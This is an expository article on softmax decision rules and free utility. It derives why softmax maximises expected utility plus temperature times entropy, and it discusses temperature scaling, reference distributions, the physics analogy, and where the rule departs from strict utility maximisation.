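# Softmax decision rules and the free utility they maximise

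## The choice rule and the ideas it rests on

A softmax decision rule chooses at random among a set of actions, giving better actions a higher probability. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the action's expected utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all use the rule, under different names, to describe how people choose or to build machines that choose. An agent that follows the rule maximises its free utility, which is its expected utility plus T times the entropy of its choice. It will sometimes take an action that it rates below another, which looks like a mistake by the usual standard of rationality.

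### Expected utility and the strict maximiser

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to getting a prize and 0 to not getting it, and can choose among three actions. The first always brings the prize, so its expected utility is 1. The second brings the prize with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The third never brings the prize, so its expected utility is 0.

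A strict maximiser always takes an action with the highest expected utility, which in this case is the first action. The principle that a rational agent behaves like this goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944), Savage (1954) and Anscombe and Aumann (1963), and *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality* (2010) bases its own statement of the principle on these works. The theory derives utilities from preferences. If an agent's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a way to assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

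More than one such assignment is possible, because adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) builds on this standard result, which has a consequence for the temperature, discussed below.

A strict maximiser ignores the size of an advantage. It would still reject the second action if that action were worth 0.999. If the two actions were worth the same, it could choose either or toss a coin.

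### The softmax rule and its temperature

Written out in full, the softmax rule gives action a the probability

p(a) = exp(u(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(u(b)/T) over every available action b. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that chooses like this is a thermaliser.

With the three actions above and T = 1, the exponentials are exp(1) = 2.72, exp(0.8) = 2.23 and exp(0) = 1. They sum to 5.94, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. Lower temperatures pull the choice towards the best action:

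| Temperature | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0 | Expected utility of the whole choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| T = 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| T = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.996 |

The easiest way to see what T does is to compare two actions at a time. In the ratio of their probabilities Z cancels, which leaves

p(a)/p(b) = exp((u(a) − u(b))/T).

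The odds between two actions therefore depend only on the difference in their expected utilities divided by the temperature. When the difference equals the temperature, the odds favour the better action by about 2.7 to 1. They rise to 7.4 to 1 when the difference is twice the temperature and 148 to 1 when it is five times the temperature. In the middle row of the table, the expected utilities of the first two actions differ by exactly the temperature, and their probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, give odds of about 2.7 to 1.

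It also follows that T has the same units as utility. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the gaps, and so the choice probabilities, unchanged. Multiplying every utility by 100 also multiplies the gaps by 100, so T must be multiplied by 100 to keep the probabilities the same. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so a temperature of 0.2 means nothing until we fix that unit. Pitis argues that any claim about the right temperature is vacuous without a scale for the rewards.

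At very high temperatures, all the exponents u/T are close to 0, so their exponentials are close to 1 and the agent chooses almost evenly. At T = 10, the probabilities of the three actions are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the best action tends to 1. If several actions tie for best, they share that probability equally.

A thermaliser makes small mistakes more often than large ones, and the disproportion grows as it cools. At T = 0.05, the agent takes the action worth 0.8 about once in 56 choices and the worthless one about twice in a billion. The rule therefore differs from a cruder model of error in which the agent usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random. Because T is always positive, no action has a probability of exactly 0.

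A thermaliser also responds smoothly to changes in its actions' expected utilities. If the first action's expected utility stays at 1 while the second's rises from 0.99 to 1.01, a strict maximiser switches from never taking the second action to always taking it. A thermaliser at T = 0.2 only raises the probability of the second action from 0.49 to 0.51. This smoothness matters mainly when several agents must each respond to what the others will do.

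### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a player's pure strategies are the definite courses of action it can take, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A thermaliser's choice is always a mixed strategy, even when it has no opponent.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0; if they differ, the payoffs are reversed. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability 0.7. The first player's expected payoff is then 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. A strict maximiser in the first player's position always shows heads. A thermaliser with T = 0.2 shows heads with probability 0.88, because the difference of 0.4 between the expected payoffs is twice the temperature.

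A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could raise its own expected utility by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each player showing heads half the time. Heads and tails then give each player the same expected utility of 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

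Other games have equilibria without any mixing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

The even mix in matching pennies is an equilibrium because each player is indifferent between heads and tails. But an indifferent strict maximiser has no reason to mix evenly. It would do equally well by always showing heads while its opponent kept mixing evenly, though the opponent could then exploit it. A thermaliser choosing between two actions of equal worth takes each with probability one half. The equilibrium for thermalisers is called the logit equilibrium, in which each player's mixed strategy is its softmax response to the strategies of the others.

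### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a choice that takes each action a with probability p(a), it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an action of probability 0 contributes nothing. The quantity −ln p(a) is small for a likely action and large for an unlikely one, so it works as a measure of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. Take an agent that chooses one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The surprise is 0.105 in the first case and 2.303 in the second, and the average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. A fair coin has entropy ln 2, or 0.693. A certain choice has entropy 0, and the largest value for n actions is ln n, which only an even choice reaches.

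For the three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the thermaliser's entropy is 1.03 at T = 1, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.10. It falls to 0.61 at T = 0.2 and to 0.09 at T = 0.05. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what the actions are worth. An agent that takes the best action nine times in ten and the worst once has the same entropy as one with those two probabilities swapped.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same actions. The divergence of p from q is

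D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), the divergence of p from q is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51, while the divergence of q from p is only 0.37. Because the measure is not symmetric, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if any action has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

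When q gives each of n actions equal probability, the divergence of p from q is ln n − H(p), the amount by which the entropy of p falls short of its maximum. In the example just given, this is 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37. Rewarding an agent for entropy is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising it for moving away from equal probabilities.

### The analogy with physics

The word "temperature" comes from statistical mechanics. In 1868, while working on gases, Ludwig Boltzmann found the distribution now named after him. Under this distribution, a system in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings is in a given state with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Lower-energy states are more likely, but all states become almost equally likely at very high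 temperatures. As T approaches zero, the system settles into its lowest-energy state. Replacing negative energy with utility, and measuring T in units of utility so that k drops out, gives the softmax rule.

The analogy also covers what the distribution optimises. Among all distributions over a system's states, Boltzmann's has the lowest free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. Reversing the sign turns the minimum into a maximum and gives expected utility plus temperature times entropy. Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, chose the name "free utility" with this parallel in mind. They use the physics to interpret the cost of working out what to do, treating information costs like thermodynamic ones. The mathematics holds without that interpretation. Unlike a physical temperature, which belongs to a system's surroundings, T in a decision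 rule is a parameter that somebody sets or estimates.

### Where the rule comes from and what people call it

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the general form in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. In the version in Decision Science News's account of his career, each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options. Luce derived this from an axiom about how choice probabilities behave when the set of options changes. The softmax rule is the special case in which an option's strength is exp(u/T), but Luce's rule doesn't require strengths to be exponential. If the strengths were the utilities themselves, the actions worth 1 and 0.8 would have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, and the rule would not cover the third action, because its strength would be 0 rather than positive.

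In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan traces the classical model of random choice to Theorem 3 of Luce's book. Horan also notes that the model is difficult to apply because real data, from consumer purchases to international trade, almost always contain options that nobody chooses. Luce's model gives every option a positive probability, so it does not fit such data exactly, and a growing literature extends it to allow zero probabilities.

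Economists call the softmax rule logit choice, or multinomial logit when there are more than two options. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, and under the rule the log-odds between two actions are the difference in their expected utilities divided by T. In machine learning the same rule is called Boltzmann rationality. Pitis describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Researchers there use it to make a learning system try a variety of actions, and also to model people. One such model, the Bradley–Terry model of how a person picks the better of two answers, is the softmax rule for two options. Papers in this tradition usually write β for 1/T, so a high β means a low temperature and choices close to those of a strict maximiser.

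Luce and Pitis use the same formula for different purposes. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, whereas Pitis asks how an artificial agent ought to choose and adopts Luce's condition as a design requirement. Evidence that people depart from the formula counts against it as a description, but does not settle whether artificial agents should be designed to follow it.

"Thermaliser" is the newest of the names. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Kosoy (2015) gave each player in a game its own temperature and proposed to "thermalize" a decision theory, so that strict maximisers would instead choose by the exponential rule. Kosoy used the noun "thermalizers" in 2016, in a study of agents that predict one another with limited computing power. The definition in that study uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e and measures entropy in base-2 logarithms. This changes only the scale of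 the temperature, so a thermaliser with T = 1 in the exponential form makes the same choices as one with T = ln 2, or about 0.69, in Kosoy's.

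## Free utility and why the rule maximises it

For an agent that takes each action a with probability p(a), free utility is

F(p) = Σ p(a) u(a) + T H(p),

where the sum is the expected utility of the whole choice and H(p) is its entropy. The temperature T works as a price, the amount of expected utility that one unit of entropy is worth. Only the randomness of the agent's own choice counts towards H. If an action leads to a lottery, u(a) already averages over the lottery's outcomes, and uncertainty about them adds nothing to the entropy term.

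For the three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, the softmax probabilities at T = 0.2 are 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. Their expected utility is 0.942 and their entropy is 0.610, which contributes 0.122 at a price of 0.2, so the free utility is 1.064. A strict maximiser has an expected utility of 1 and an entropy of 0, for a free utility of 1. Here are the figures for those two choices and two others:

| Choice at T = 0.2 | Expected utility | T × entropy | Free utility |
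|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.942 | 0.122 | 1.064 |
| Always the action worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A fair coin between the actions worth 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.139 | 1.039 |
| Each action a third of the time | 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.820 |

Softmax has the highest free utility of these four distributions, and of all distributions over the three actions. The proof takes only a few lines.

### The KL identity

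Write s(a) for the softmax probability exp(u(a)/T)/Z. Taking logarithms gives ln s(a) = u(a)/T − ln Z, and rearranging gives

u(a) = T ln Z + T ln s(a).

Now substitute this for u(a) in the definition of free utility. The probabilities p(a) add up to 1, so the constant T ln Z comes out of the sum:

F(p) = T ln Z + T Σ p(a) ln s(a) − T Σ p(a) ln p(a).

The two sums combine into −T Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/s(a)), which is −T times the KL divergence of p from s. Therefore

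F(p) = T ln Z − T D(p‖s).

The term T ln Z depends on the utilities and the temperature but not on p, so the agent's choice of p affects only the divergence. Free utility is highest where the divergence is lowest.

The lowest value of the divergence is 0, and only p = s reaches it. To see why, use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = s(a)/p(a) for each action that has positive probability under p gives

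−D(p‖s) = Σ p(a) ln(s(a)/p(a)) ≤ Σ (s(a) − p(a)) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the p(a) sum to 1 and the s(a) for the same actions sum to at most 1. Equality throughout requires s(a) = p(a) for every action.

So softmax is the unique maximiser of free utility, the maximum is T ln Z, and any other choice loses exactly T times its KL divergence from softmax. The strict maximiser's choice has a divergence of 0.318 from softmax, so it loses 0.2 × 0.318 = 0.064, which is the gap between 1.064 and 1 in the table. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.125 and the loss is 0.025. Small departures from softmax lose very little free utility. An agent that takes the best action with probability 0.70 instead of 0.727, and makes up the difference with the action worth 0.8, loses less than 0.0004.

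Other methods also give the maximum. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, write free utility as T times the average of ln(exp(u(a)/T)/p(a)). An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of exp(u(a)/T)/p(a) is at most Z, so free utility is at most T ln Z. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, use convex analysis. Entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities, so free utility has a single peak, and the standard conditions for a constrained maximum locate it at softmax. Unlike these methods, the KL identity also gives the exact loss from every other choice of probabilities.

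### Why worse actions keep some probability

The equation for u(a) also explains how the rule balances its two terms. It can be rearranged as

u(a) + T × (−ln s(a)) = T ln Z,

and −ln s(a) is the surprise of action a. Under softmax, then, an action's utility plus T times its surprise is the same for every action. In the example the three sums are 1 + 0.2 × 0.318, 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.318 and 0 + 0.2 × 5.318, each equal to 1.064. If the sums differed, the agent could raise its free utility by moving a little probability to the action with the larger sum.

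An action with probability 0 has infinite surprise, so giving it some probability always increases free utility. Suppose a strict maximiser moves a probability of 0.001 from the best action to the worthless one. Its expected utility falls by 0.001, but its entropy rises from 0 to 0.0079, which adds 0.0016 to free utility at T = 0.2. As the worthless action becomes more likely, each further increase adds less entropy. At the softmax probabilities, no such shift increases free utility.

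An agent can end up at this point without valuing randomness for its own sake. One that cared only about expected utility, but could not bring its entropy below 0.610, would choose exactly as the thermaliser does. Any other choice with at least that much entropy has an expected utility below 0.942, since otherwise its free utility would be at least 1.064, which only softmax achieves. For this agent, T is the rate at which expected utility would rise if the minimum entropy were lowered. By the same argument, softmax has the highest entropy of all choices with an expected utility of at least 0.942. Ortega and Braun relate these two descriptions to two ways of finding a physical equilibrium, by minimising energy at a fixed entropy or by maximising entropy at a fixed energy.

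### The soft maximum and the cost in expected utility

The highest free utility that a set of actions allows,

T ln Z = T ln Σ exp(u(a)/T),

is the soft maximum of their utilities. The name needs some care, because, as Gao and Pavel warn, writers on optimisation often call this number "softmax", the word that others use for the choice probabilities.

The soft maximum lies close to the ordinary maximum when T is small. Let m be the utility of the best action and n the number of actions. The sum Z includes the term exp(m/T), so it is at least that large. None of its n terms is larger, so Z is at most n exp(m/T). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives

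m ≤ T ln Z ≤ m + T ln n.

The upper limit holds with equality when all n actions are equally good.

The lower limit bounds how much expected utility a thermaliser gives up. Its free utility, T ln Z, is at least m, so its expected utility is at least m − T H(s). Since entropy never exceeds ln n, the expected utility of the softmax choice is within T ln n of the best action's.

For three actions at T = 0.2, the bound T ln n is 0.220, while the shortfall in the example is 0.058. The shortfall is always below the bound, because entropy reaches ln n only when the actions are equally good, and then there is no shortfall. With three actions, the shortfall is at most 0.46T, which occurs when the two inferior actions are both 1.46T below the best.

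The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, a temperature of 0.0091 is low enough for three actions and one of 0.00072 for a million. But at a fixed temperature, many poor actions can together be much more likely than a good one. With a million actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, and T = 0.1, the good action is about 22,000 times as likely as any single bad one, but the agent takes it only about 2% of the time. The bound T ln n is then 1.38, which is more than the whole range of utilities, so it guarantees nothing.

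The soft maximum also has a simple derivative. Increasing u(a) slightly changes only one term of Z, and differentiating gives

∂(T ln Z)/∂u(a) = T × (1/Z) × exp(u(a)/T)/T = s(a).

The soft maximum rises with an action's utility at a rate equal to that action's probability. In Gao and Pavel's terms, softmax is the gradient of the log-sum-exp function, their name for the soft maximum. In the example, raising the utility of the second action from 0.8 to 0.81 raises the soft maximum by about 0.268 × 0.01 = 0.0027. The agent would also adjust its probabilities slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the soft maximum because the probabilities were already optimal.

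Making an option better can lower a thermaliser's expected utility, but never its free utility. If the worthless action's utility rises from 0 to 0.1, the thermaliser takes that action more often, and its expected utility falls from 0.9416 to 0.9394, while its free utility rises from 1.0636 to 1.0643.

### Choosing relative to a default

The entropy term treats all actions alike, but an agent may have habits, or prior knowledge about which actions tend to be good. A reference distribution q can represent these. The agent then maximises

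G(p) = Σ p(a) u(a) − T D(p‖q),

which charges it T times the KL divergence for departing from q.

This problem reduces to the earlier one. Since −T ln(p(a)/q(a)) = −T ln p(a) + T ln q(a), G(p) is the free utility that p would have if each action's utility were u(a) + T ln q(a). The best choice is the softmax of these adjusted utilities,

p\*(a) = q(a) exp(u(a)/T) / Z_q,

where Z_q is the sum of q(b) exp(u(b)/T) over all actions b. The highest value of G is T ln Z_q, and any other choice p loses T D(p‖p\*).

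The odds between two actions are now their odds under q multiplied by exp of their utility difference over T. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) compares this to Bayesian updating, with q as the prior and exp(u/T) as the likelihood. Suppose the agent's default is to take the worthless action with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. At T = 0.2, the optimal probabilities are 0.703 and 0.259 for the other two actions and 0.038 for the worthless one. The default makes the worthless action nearly eight times as likely as it is under plain softmax, but its lower utility still makes it the least likely of the three. An action with zero probability under q keeps zero probability however high its utility, because giving it any probability would incur an infinite penalty.

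As T rises, the agent's choice probabilities approach its default q, and T ln Z_q approaches the expected utility of following q. As T falls towards 0, the choice concentrates on the best action that has nonzero probability under q. Ortega and colleagues also let T take negative values. The formula for p\* then shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones, and they use it to model an opponent trying to harm the agent.

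A reference distribution also removes the entropy term's dependence on how actions are labelled. Suppose an agent has only one available action, worth 1. Relabelling it as two identical actions raises the soft maximum from 1 to 1 + T ln 2, or 1.14 at T = 0.2, though the agent has no new choices. If q divides the original action's probability between the two labels, T ln Z_q stays at 1. Ortega and colleagues prove this for an option split into any number of sub-options.

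When q gives all n actions equal probability, D(p‖q) equals ln n − H(p), and so

G(p) = F(p) − T ln n.

The best choice is still ordinary softmax, and only the maximum value changes. In the example, it drops from 1.064 to 1.064 − 0.220 = 0.844. For any q, the highest value of G lies between the expected utility of following q and the utility of the best action. The soft maximum, by contrast, exceeds the best action's utility whenever there is more than one action.

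The names can be confusing. Ortega and Braun (2010, 2011) and Kosoy use "free utility" to mean expected utility plus T times entropy. In the 2011 paper, the version with a reference distribution is a difference in free utility. The agent starts with a utility function whose softmax is q, then acquires an additional utility u. G(p) is its new free utility minus its original free utility. The reference distribution q describes how the agent behaved before it took u into account.

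*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) calls the same quantity the "negative free energy difference". The 2015 paper shortens this to "free energy" but notes in a footnote that the longer name is the accurate one. Both papers call its maximum the certainty equivalent, the sure gain that the agent would value as highly as the whole choice. One corollary in the 2012 paper omits q from the normalising sum, but a later statement of the formula includes it.

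### Free energy and the limits of the analogy

Free utility corresponds to physical free energy with the sign reversed, and the KL identity also has a physical counterpart. *Second law and Landauer principle far from equilibrium* (Esposito and Van den Broeck, 2011) shows that a system away from equilibrium has more free energy than it would in equilibrium. The excess is T times the KL divergence of its distribution from the Boltzmann distribution, with T in units of energy. The same expression gives the amount by which a thermaliser that departs from softmax falls short of its maximum free utility.

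A physical system can do work with that excess. Esposito and Van den Broeck take a gas of N particles confined to the left half of a box. Its distribution has a KL divergence of N ln 2 from the equilibrium distribution for the whole box. The gas can do N T ln 2 of work if it expands slowly against a movable wall at constant temperature, but it does no work if somebody removes the wall and lets it fill the box.

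A thermaliser cannot draw on its entropy term in this way. At T = 0.2 its free utility is 1.064 but its average utility is 0.942, and it cannot convert the remaining 0.122 into anything it wants. The physical reason for the Boltzmann distribution doesn't carry over either. *The power of being explicit* (2018) explains that a system in contact with a large reservoir shares a fixed total of energy with it, and that the equilibrium distribution maximises their combined entropy. An agent doesn't share a fixed stock of utility with its surroundings, and no second law of thermodynamics drives its choices towards softmax. The paper adds that even in physics, free energy is not an energy in a fundamental sense, because it isn't conserved.

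Ortega and Braun read the physics more literally. They claim that a decision-maker must change its physical state to settle on a choice, and that such changes take work. Their 2012 paper describes a single molecule in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume with a piston takes work of −kT ln p, where T is the temperature in degrees and k is Boltzmann's constant. The work is proportional to the information gained about where the molecule is. They then replace the molecule with a coin, a door and a train, each of which can be in one of two positions. Setting any of them to a known position gives the same amount of information, but moving a train takes far more work than moving a molecule.

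On this reading, the temperature in the decision rule is an exchange rate between information and utility, and its value depends on the agent's machinery. The reading also assumes that the effort of deciding grows in proportion to the KL divergence from the default. Ortega and Braun support this assumption with axioms about such effort.

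## Where the rule departs from strict utility maximisation

### The scale of the utilities

Standard utility theory has no temperature parameter. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves an agent's preferences between lotteries unchanged, so a strict maximiser acts as before.

Multiplying every utility by ten does not affect a strict maximiser's choices, but it does change how often a thermaliser, which follows the softmax rule, picks each action. At T = 0.2, the odds between two actions worth 1 and 0.8 rise from 2.7:1 to 22,026:1, as if the agent had cooled to T = 0.02. An agent's preferences over lotteries do not fix the scale of its utilities, so they are not enough to predict how a thermaliser will choose. We also need to know how large its utility gaps are in units of T.

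We can infer only the ratio of the utility gap to the temperature from an agent's choices. Odds of 2.7 to 1 show that the two are equal, but both could be 0.2 or both could be 2. Pitis applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly, and penalise it for drifting from a reference model. Only the ratio of the reward scale to the penalty size affects the result, so searching over both settings wastes effort.

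### Small changes in utility

A thermaliser responds smoothly to small changes in utility that would make a strict maximiser reverse its choice. To find how fast it responds, write x for exp(u(a)/T) and R for the sum of the other actions' exponentials, so that p(a) = x/(x + R). As u(a) rises, x grows at the rate x/T, and differentiating gives

∂p(a)/∂u(a) = xR / (T(x + R)²) = p(a)(1 − p(a))/T.

An action's probability responds fastest to its utility at p = 0.5, where the rate is 1/(4T). At T = 0.2 this rate is 1.25, so raising the utility of one of two equally good actions by 0.01 adds about 0.0125 to its probability. If the action already has probability 0.99, the same rise adds only about 0.0005. At T = 0.001, a rise of 0.01 takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. The response of a very cold thermaliser is still continuous, but it is hard to distinguish from a jump.

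Gavin and Jan discuss on the Effective Altruism Forum how a community should divide people and money among charitable causes. They call the strict maximiser's problem "flickering". If the top two causes look about equally good, each small piece of new information can send people from one to the other, and they report cases in which people lost years to such switches. They recommend that the community spread its resources using a softmax rule, starting at a high temperature and lowering it as the community learns.

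This works because the probabilities there are shares of a large pool, so a small change in the estimates moves only a small share. It would not help a single person who made a fresh random draw every month. Choosing between two equally good causes, that person would switch half the time even without new information, whereas a strict maximiser with settled estimates and a consistent way of breaking ties would never switch. Softmax makes the probabilities continuous, but the sequence of actions can still jump. Gavin and Jan accept that individuals should mostly stay where they are, but that is an extra rule that does not follow from softmax.

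### Actions that are never worth taking

One action dominates another if it does better whatever happens. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so a strict maximiser never cooperates. A thermaliser at T = 0.2 cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(5)), about once in 149 games. It does so even if it is certain of the payoffs and of what the other player will do.

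The agent loses little utility on average by sometimes choosing the worse action. If two actions differ in utility by g, the expected loss is g/(1 + exp(g/T)), which reaches its maximum of about 0.28T when g is about 1.28T. At T = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.056 when g is 0.26 but only 0.007 when g is 1, because the agent chooses the worse action much less often when the gap is larger.

A designer might care about the probability of a particular action as well as the average loss of utility. For that probability to fall below one in a billion, the action's utility must be about 20.7T below the best. To make the probability exactly zero, the designer has to remove the action from the menu or give it zero probability in the reference distribution.

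### Many bad options

Adding worthless actions to a menu makes no difference to a strict maximiser. It can overwhelm a thermaliser. Suppose one action is better than each of n − 1 others by a gap g. Its probability is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−g/T)),

which is at least one half only if (n − 1) exp(−g/T) is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition

T ≤ g / ln(n − 1).

In the earlier example of one action worth 1 among a million, with the rest worth 0, the limit is 1/13.8, or 0.072. The probability of the good action changes quickly around it:

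| Temperature | Probability of the good action |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The temperature must therefore be well below g/ln n for the rule to choose the good action reliably. A probability of 99% requires T to be at most g/(ln(n − 1) + ln 99), which here is 0.054. Because g/ln n depends on the logarithm of n, going from a thousand options to a million only halves it. But the number of plans can grow very fast. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to make a hundred yes-or-no decisions, and if one of these plans is better than the rest by 1, the temperature must be below 0.0144 for the rule to choose it more than half the time.

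The bad actions are together chosen more often because their probabilities add up. This does not violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two actions do not depend on which others are available.

Many inferior actions can together take most of the probability from the best one when they have the same utility, but this effect is limited when utilities are spaced apart. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality* (Braun and Ortega, 2014) considers actions whose utilities all differ by at least 1, as they would if utility were a rank. Relative to the best action, the weights are then at most 1, exp(−1/T), exp(−2/T) and so on. Their sum is below 1/(1 − exp(−1/T)) for any number of actions, so the best action has a probability above 1 − exp(−1/T). At T = 0.2, this bound is 99.3%, even with a million actions.

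### Red buses and blue buses

A menu may list the same option under different names. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a text on travel choice, calls the red bus and the blue bus perhaps the best-known case in which the odds between two options should depend on what else is available. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* sets up the example with a traveller who cares only about travel time, choosing between a car and a bus that take equally long.

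If a traveller values a car and a blue bus equally, the softmax rule gives each a probability of one half. If the company adds a red bus with the same utility and the traveller counts it as a separate option, each of the three gets one third. The car's probability falls from one half to one third, even though the two buses differ only in colour. A more sensible answer would keep the car at one half and give each bus a quarter. But that would change the odds between the car and the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

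Pitis gives an example in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer 9%.

A reference distribution q corrects both cases. Suppose q assigns probability one half to the car and one quarter to each bus. If all three have equal utility, the agent does best to choose with the probabilities in q. If the car is better by an amount equal to T, the odds of taking the car rather than a bus are 2.7 to 1, as they would be with only one bus. For the language model, q would assign one half to the distinct answer and one twentieth to each paraphrase.

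But whoever chooses q has to know which options are duplicates and choose q again when the menu changes. If the red bus stops running and the agent just rescales the old q, the car gets two thirds and the blue bus one third, so the car's share is now too large rather than too small.

In the nested logit model, which Pitis also recommends, the agent first chooses between groups of similar options and then chooses within a group, possibly at a lower temperature. In the first choice, each group's utility is the soft maximum of its members' utilities. A group of two equally good buses therefore has a higher utility than a single bus, by ln 2 times the temperature within the group (the inner temperature). If the inner and outer temperatures are equal, the buses together get two thirds of the probability, as in ordinary softmax. If the inner temperature is half the outer one, they get 59%, and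 as it falls to zero their share falls to a half. Someone still has to decide which options are similar.

### Choosing between two things and tossing a coin for them

The conflict with expected utility theory is sharpest when an agent must value a choice it will make later. Suppose two doors each lead to a prize worth 1. In one room the agent chooses a door, and in another a coin toss decides. A thermaliser chooses each door half the time, so both rooms lead to the same prizes with the same probabilities.

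The two rooms still have different free utilities. The coin toss is worth 1, because free utility counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The choice is worth 1 + T ln 2, or 1.139 at T = 0.2. An agent that ranked the rooms by free utility would give up as much as 0.139 in utility to enter the room with the choice, where it would pick each option with probability 1/2, as the coin does.

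Maximising free utility breaks the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences, when the axiom is applied to the agent's own choices. The axiom says that if an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it must also prefer a mixture of A with any third lottery to the same mixture of B with that lottery. Likewise, an agent that is indifferent between two doors must be indifferent between either door and a coin toss to choose one. The axiom makes value a linear function of probabilities, but free utility isn't linear because it includes entropy. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) makes the same observation about the version with a reference distribution.

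When options are unequal, an agent that maximises free utility can value an additional option that lowers its expected utility. Suppose an agent at T = 0.2 has one action, worth 1. Adding another worth 0.8 would raise its free utility from 1 to 1.063, so it would sacrifice up to 0.063 in utility for the addition. But its expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.946, because it would take the worse action 27% of the time.

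An agent could instead choose by softmax but value its situation by expected utility alone. It would then satisfy the axiom when comparing the two rooms, but it would give up as much as 0.054 to have the second action removed, since it knows that it will sometimes take it. Under the other valuation, the agent would give something up to gain an option that lowers its expected utility. A strict maximiser would give up nothing in either case. Pitis responds to the conflict by applying the axiom to chance events but not to the agent's own choices.

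### Averaging before taking exponentials

A thermaliser treats chance within a single action as expected utility theory does. For example, a sure utility of 0.5 and an even gamble between utilities of 0 and 1 both have an expected utility of 0.5. Both therefore get the weight exp(0.5/T), and an agent choosing between them picks each half the time.

A similar-looking rule takes the exponential of each outcome's utility before averaging. At T = 0.2, the sure option still has the weight exp(2.5) = 12.2, but the gamble now has the weight (exp(0) + exp(5))/2 = 74.7, so the agent takes the gamble 86% of the time. This rule favours risk because the exponential inflates good outcomes far more than bad ones.

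The mistake can arise in a program that finds an action by random sampling. Suppose the program draws an action together with one of its possible outcomes, accepts the pair with a probability proportional to exp(u/T) for that outcome, and carries out the accepted action. The gamble wins in 99.3% of the accepted pairs that contain it, although in reality it wins only half the time. The program in effect chooses as if taking the gamble made a win more likely.

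Braun and Ortega describe the general case, in which an agent has to estimate expected utilities by sampling and has a separate parameter β for outcomes. The agent values an action at (1/β) ln E[exp(βU)], where U is the uncertain utility of the outcome and E denotes the average. For small β, this is approximately the expected utility plus β/2 times the variance of U. The even gamble has a variance of 0.25, so at β = 0.5 the approximation gives 0.5625, close to the exact 0.562. At β = 5, which corresponds to T = 0.2 in the example, the exact value is 0.863, and the approximation no longer works.

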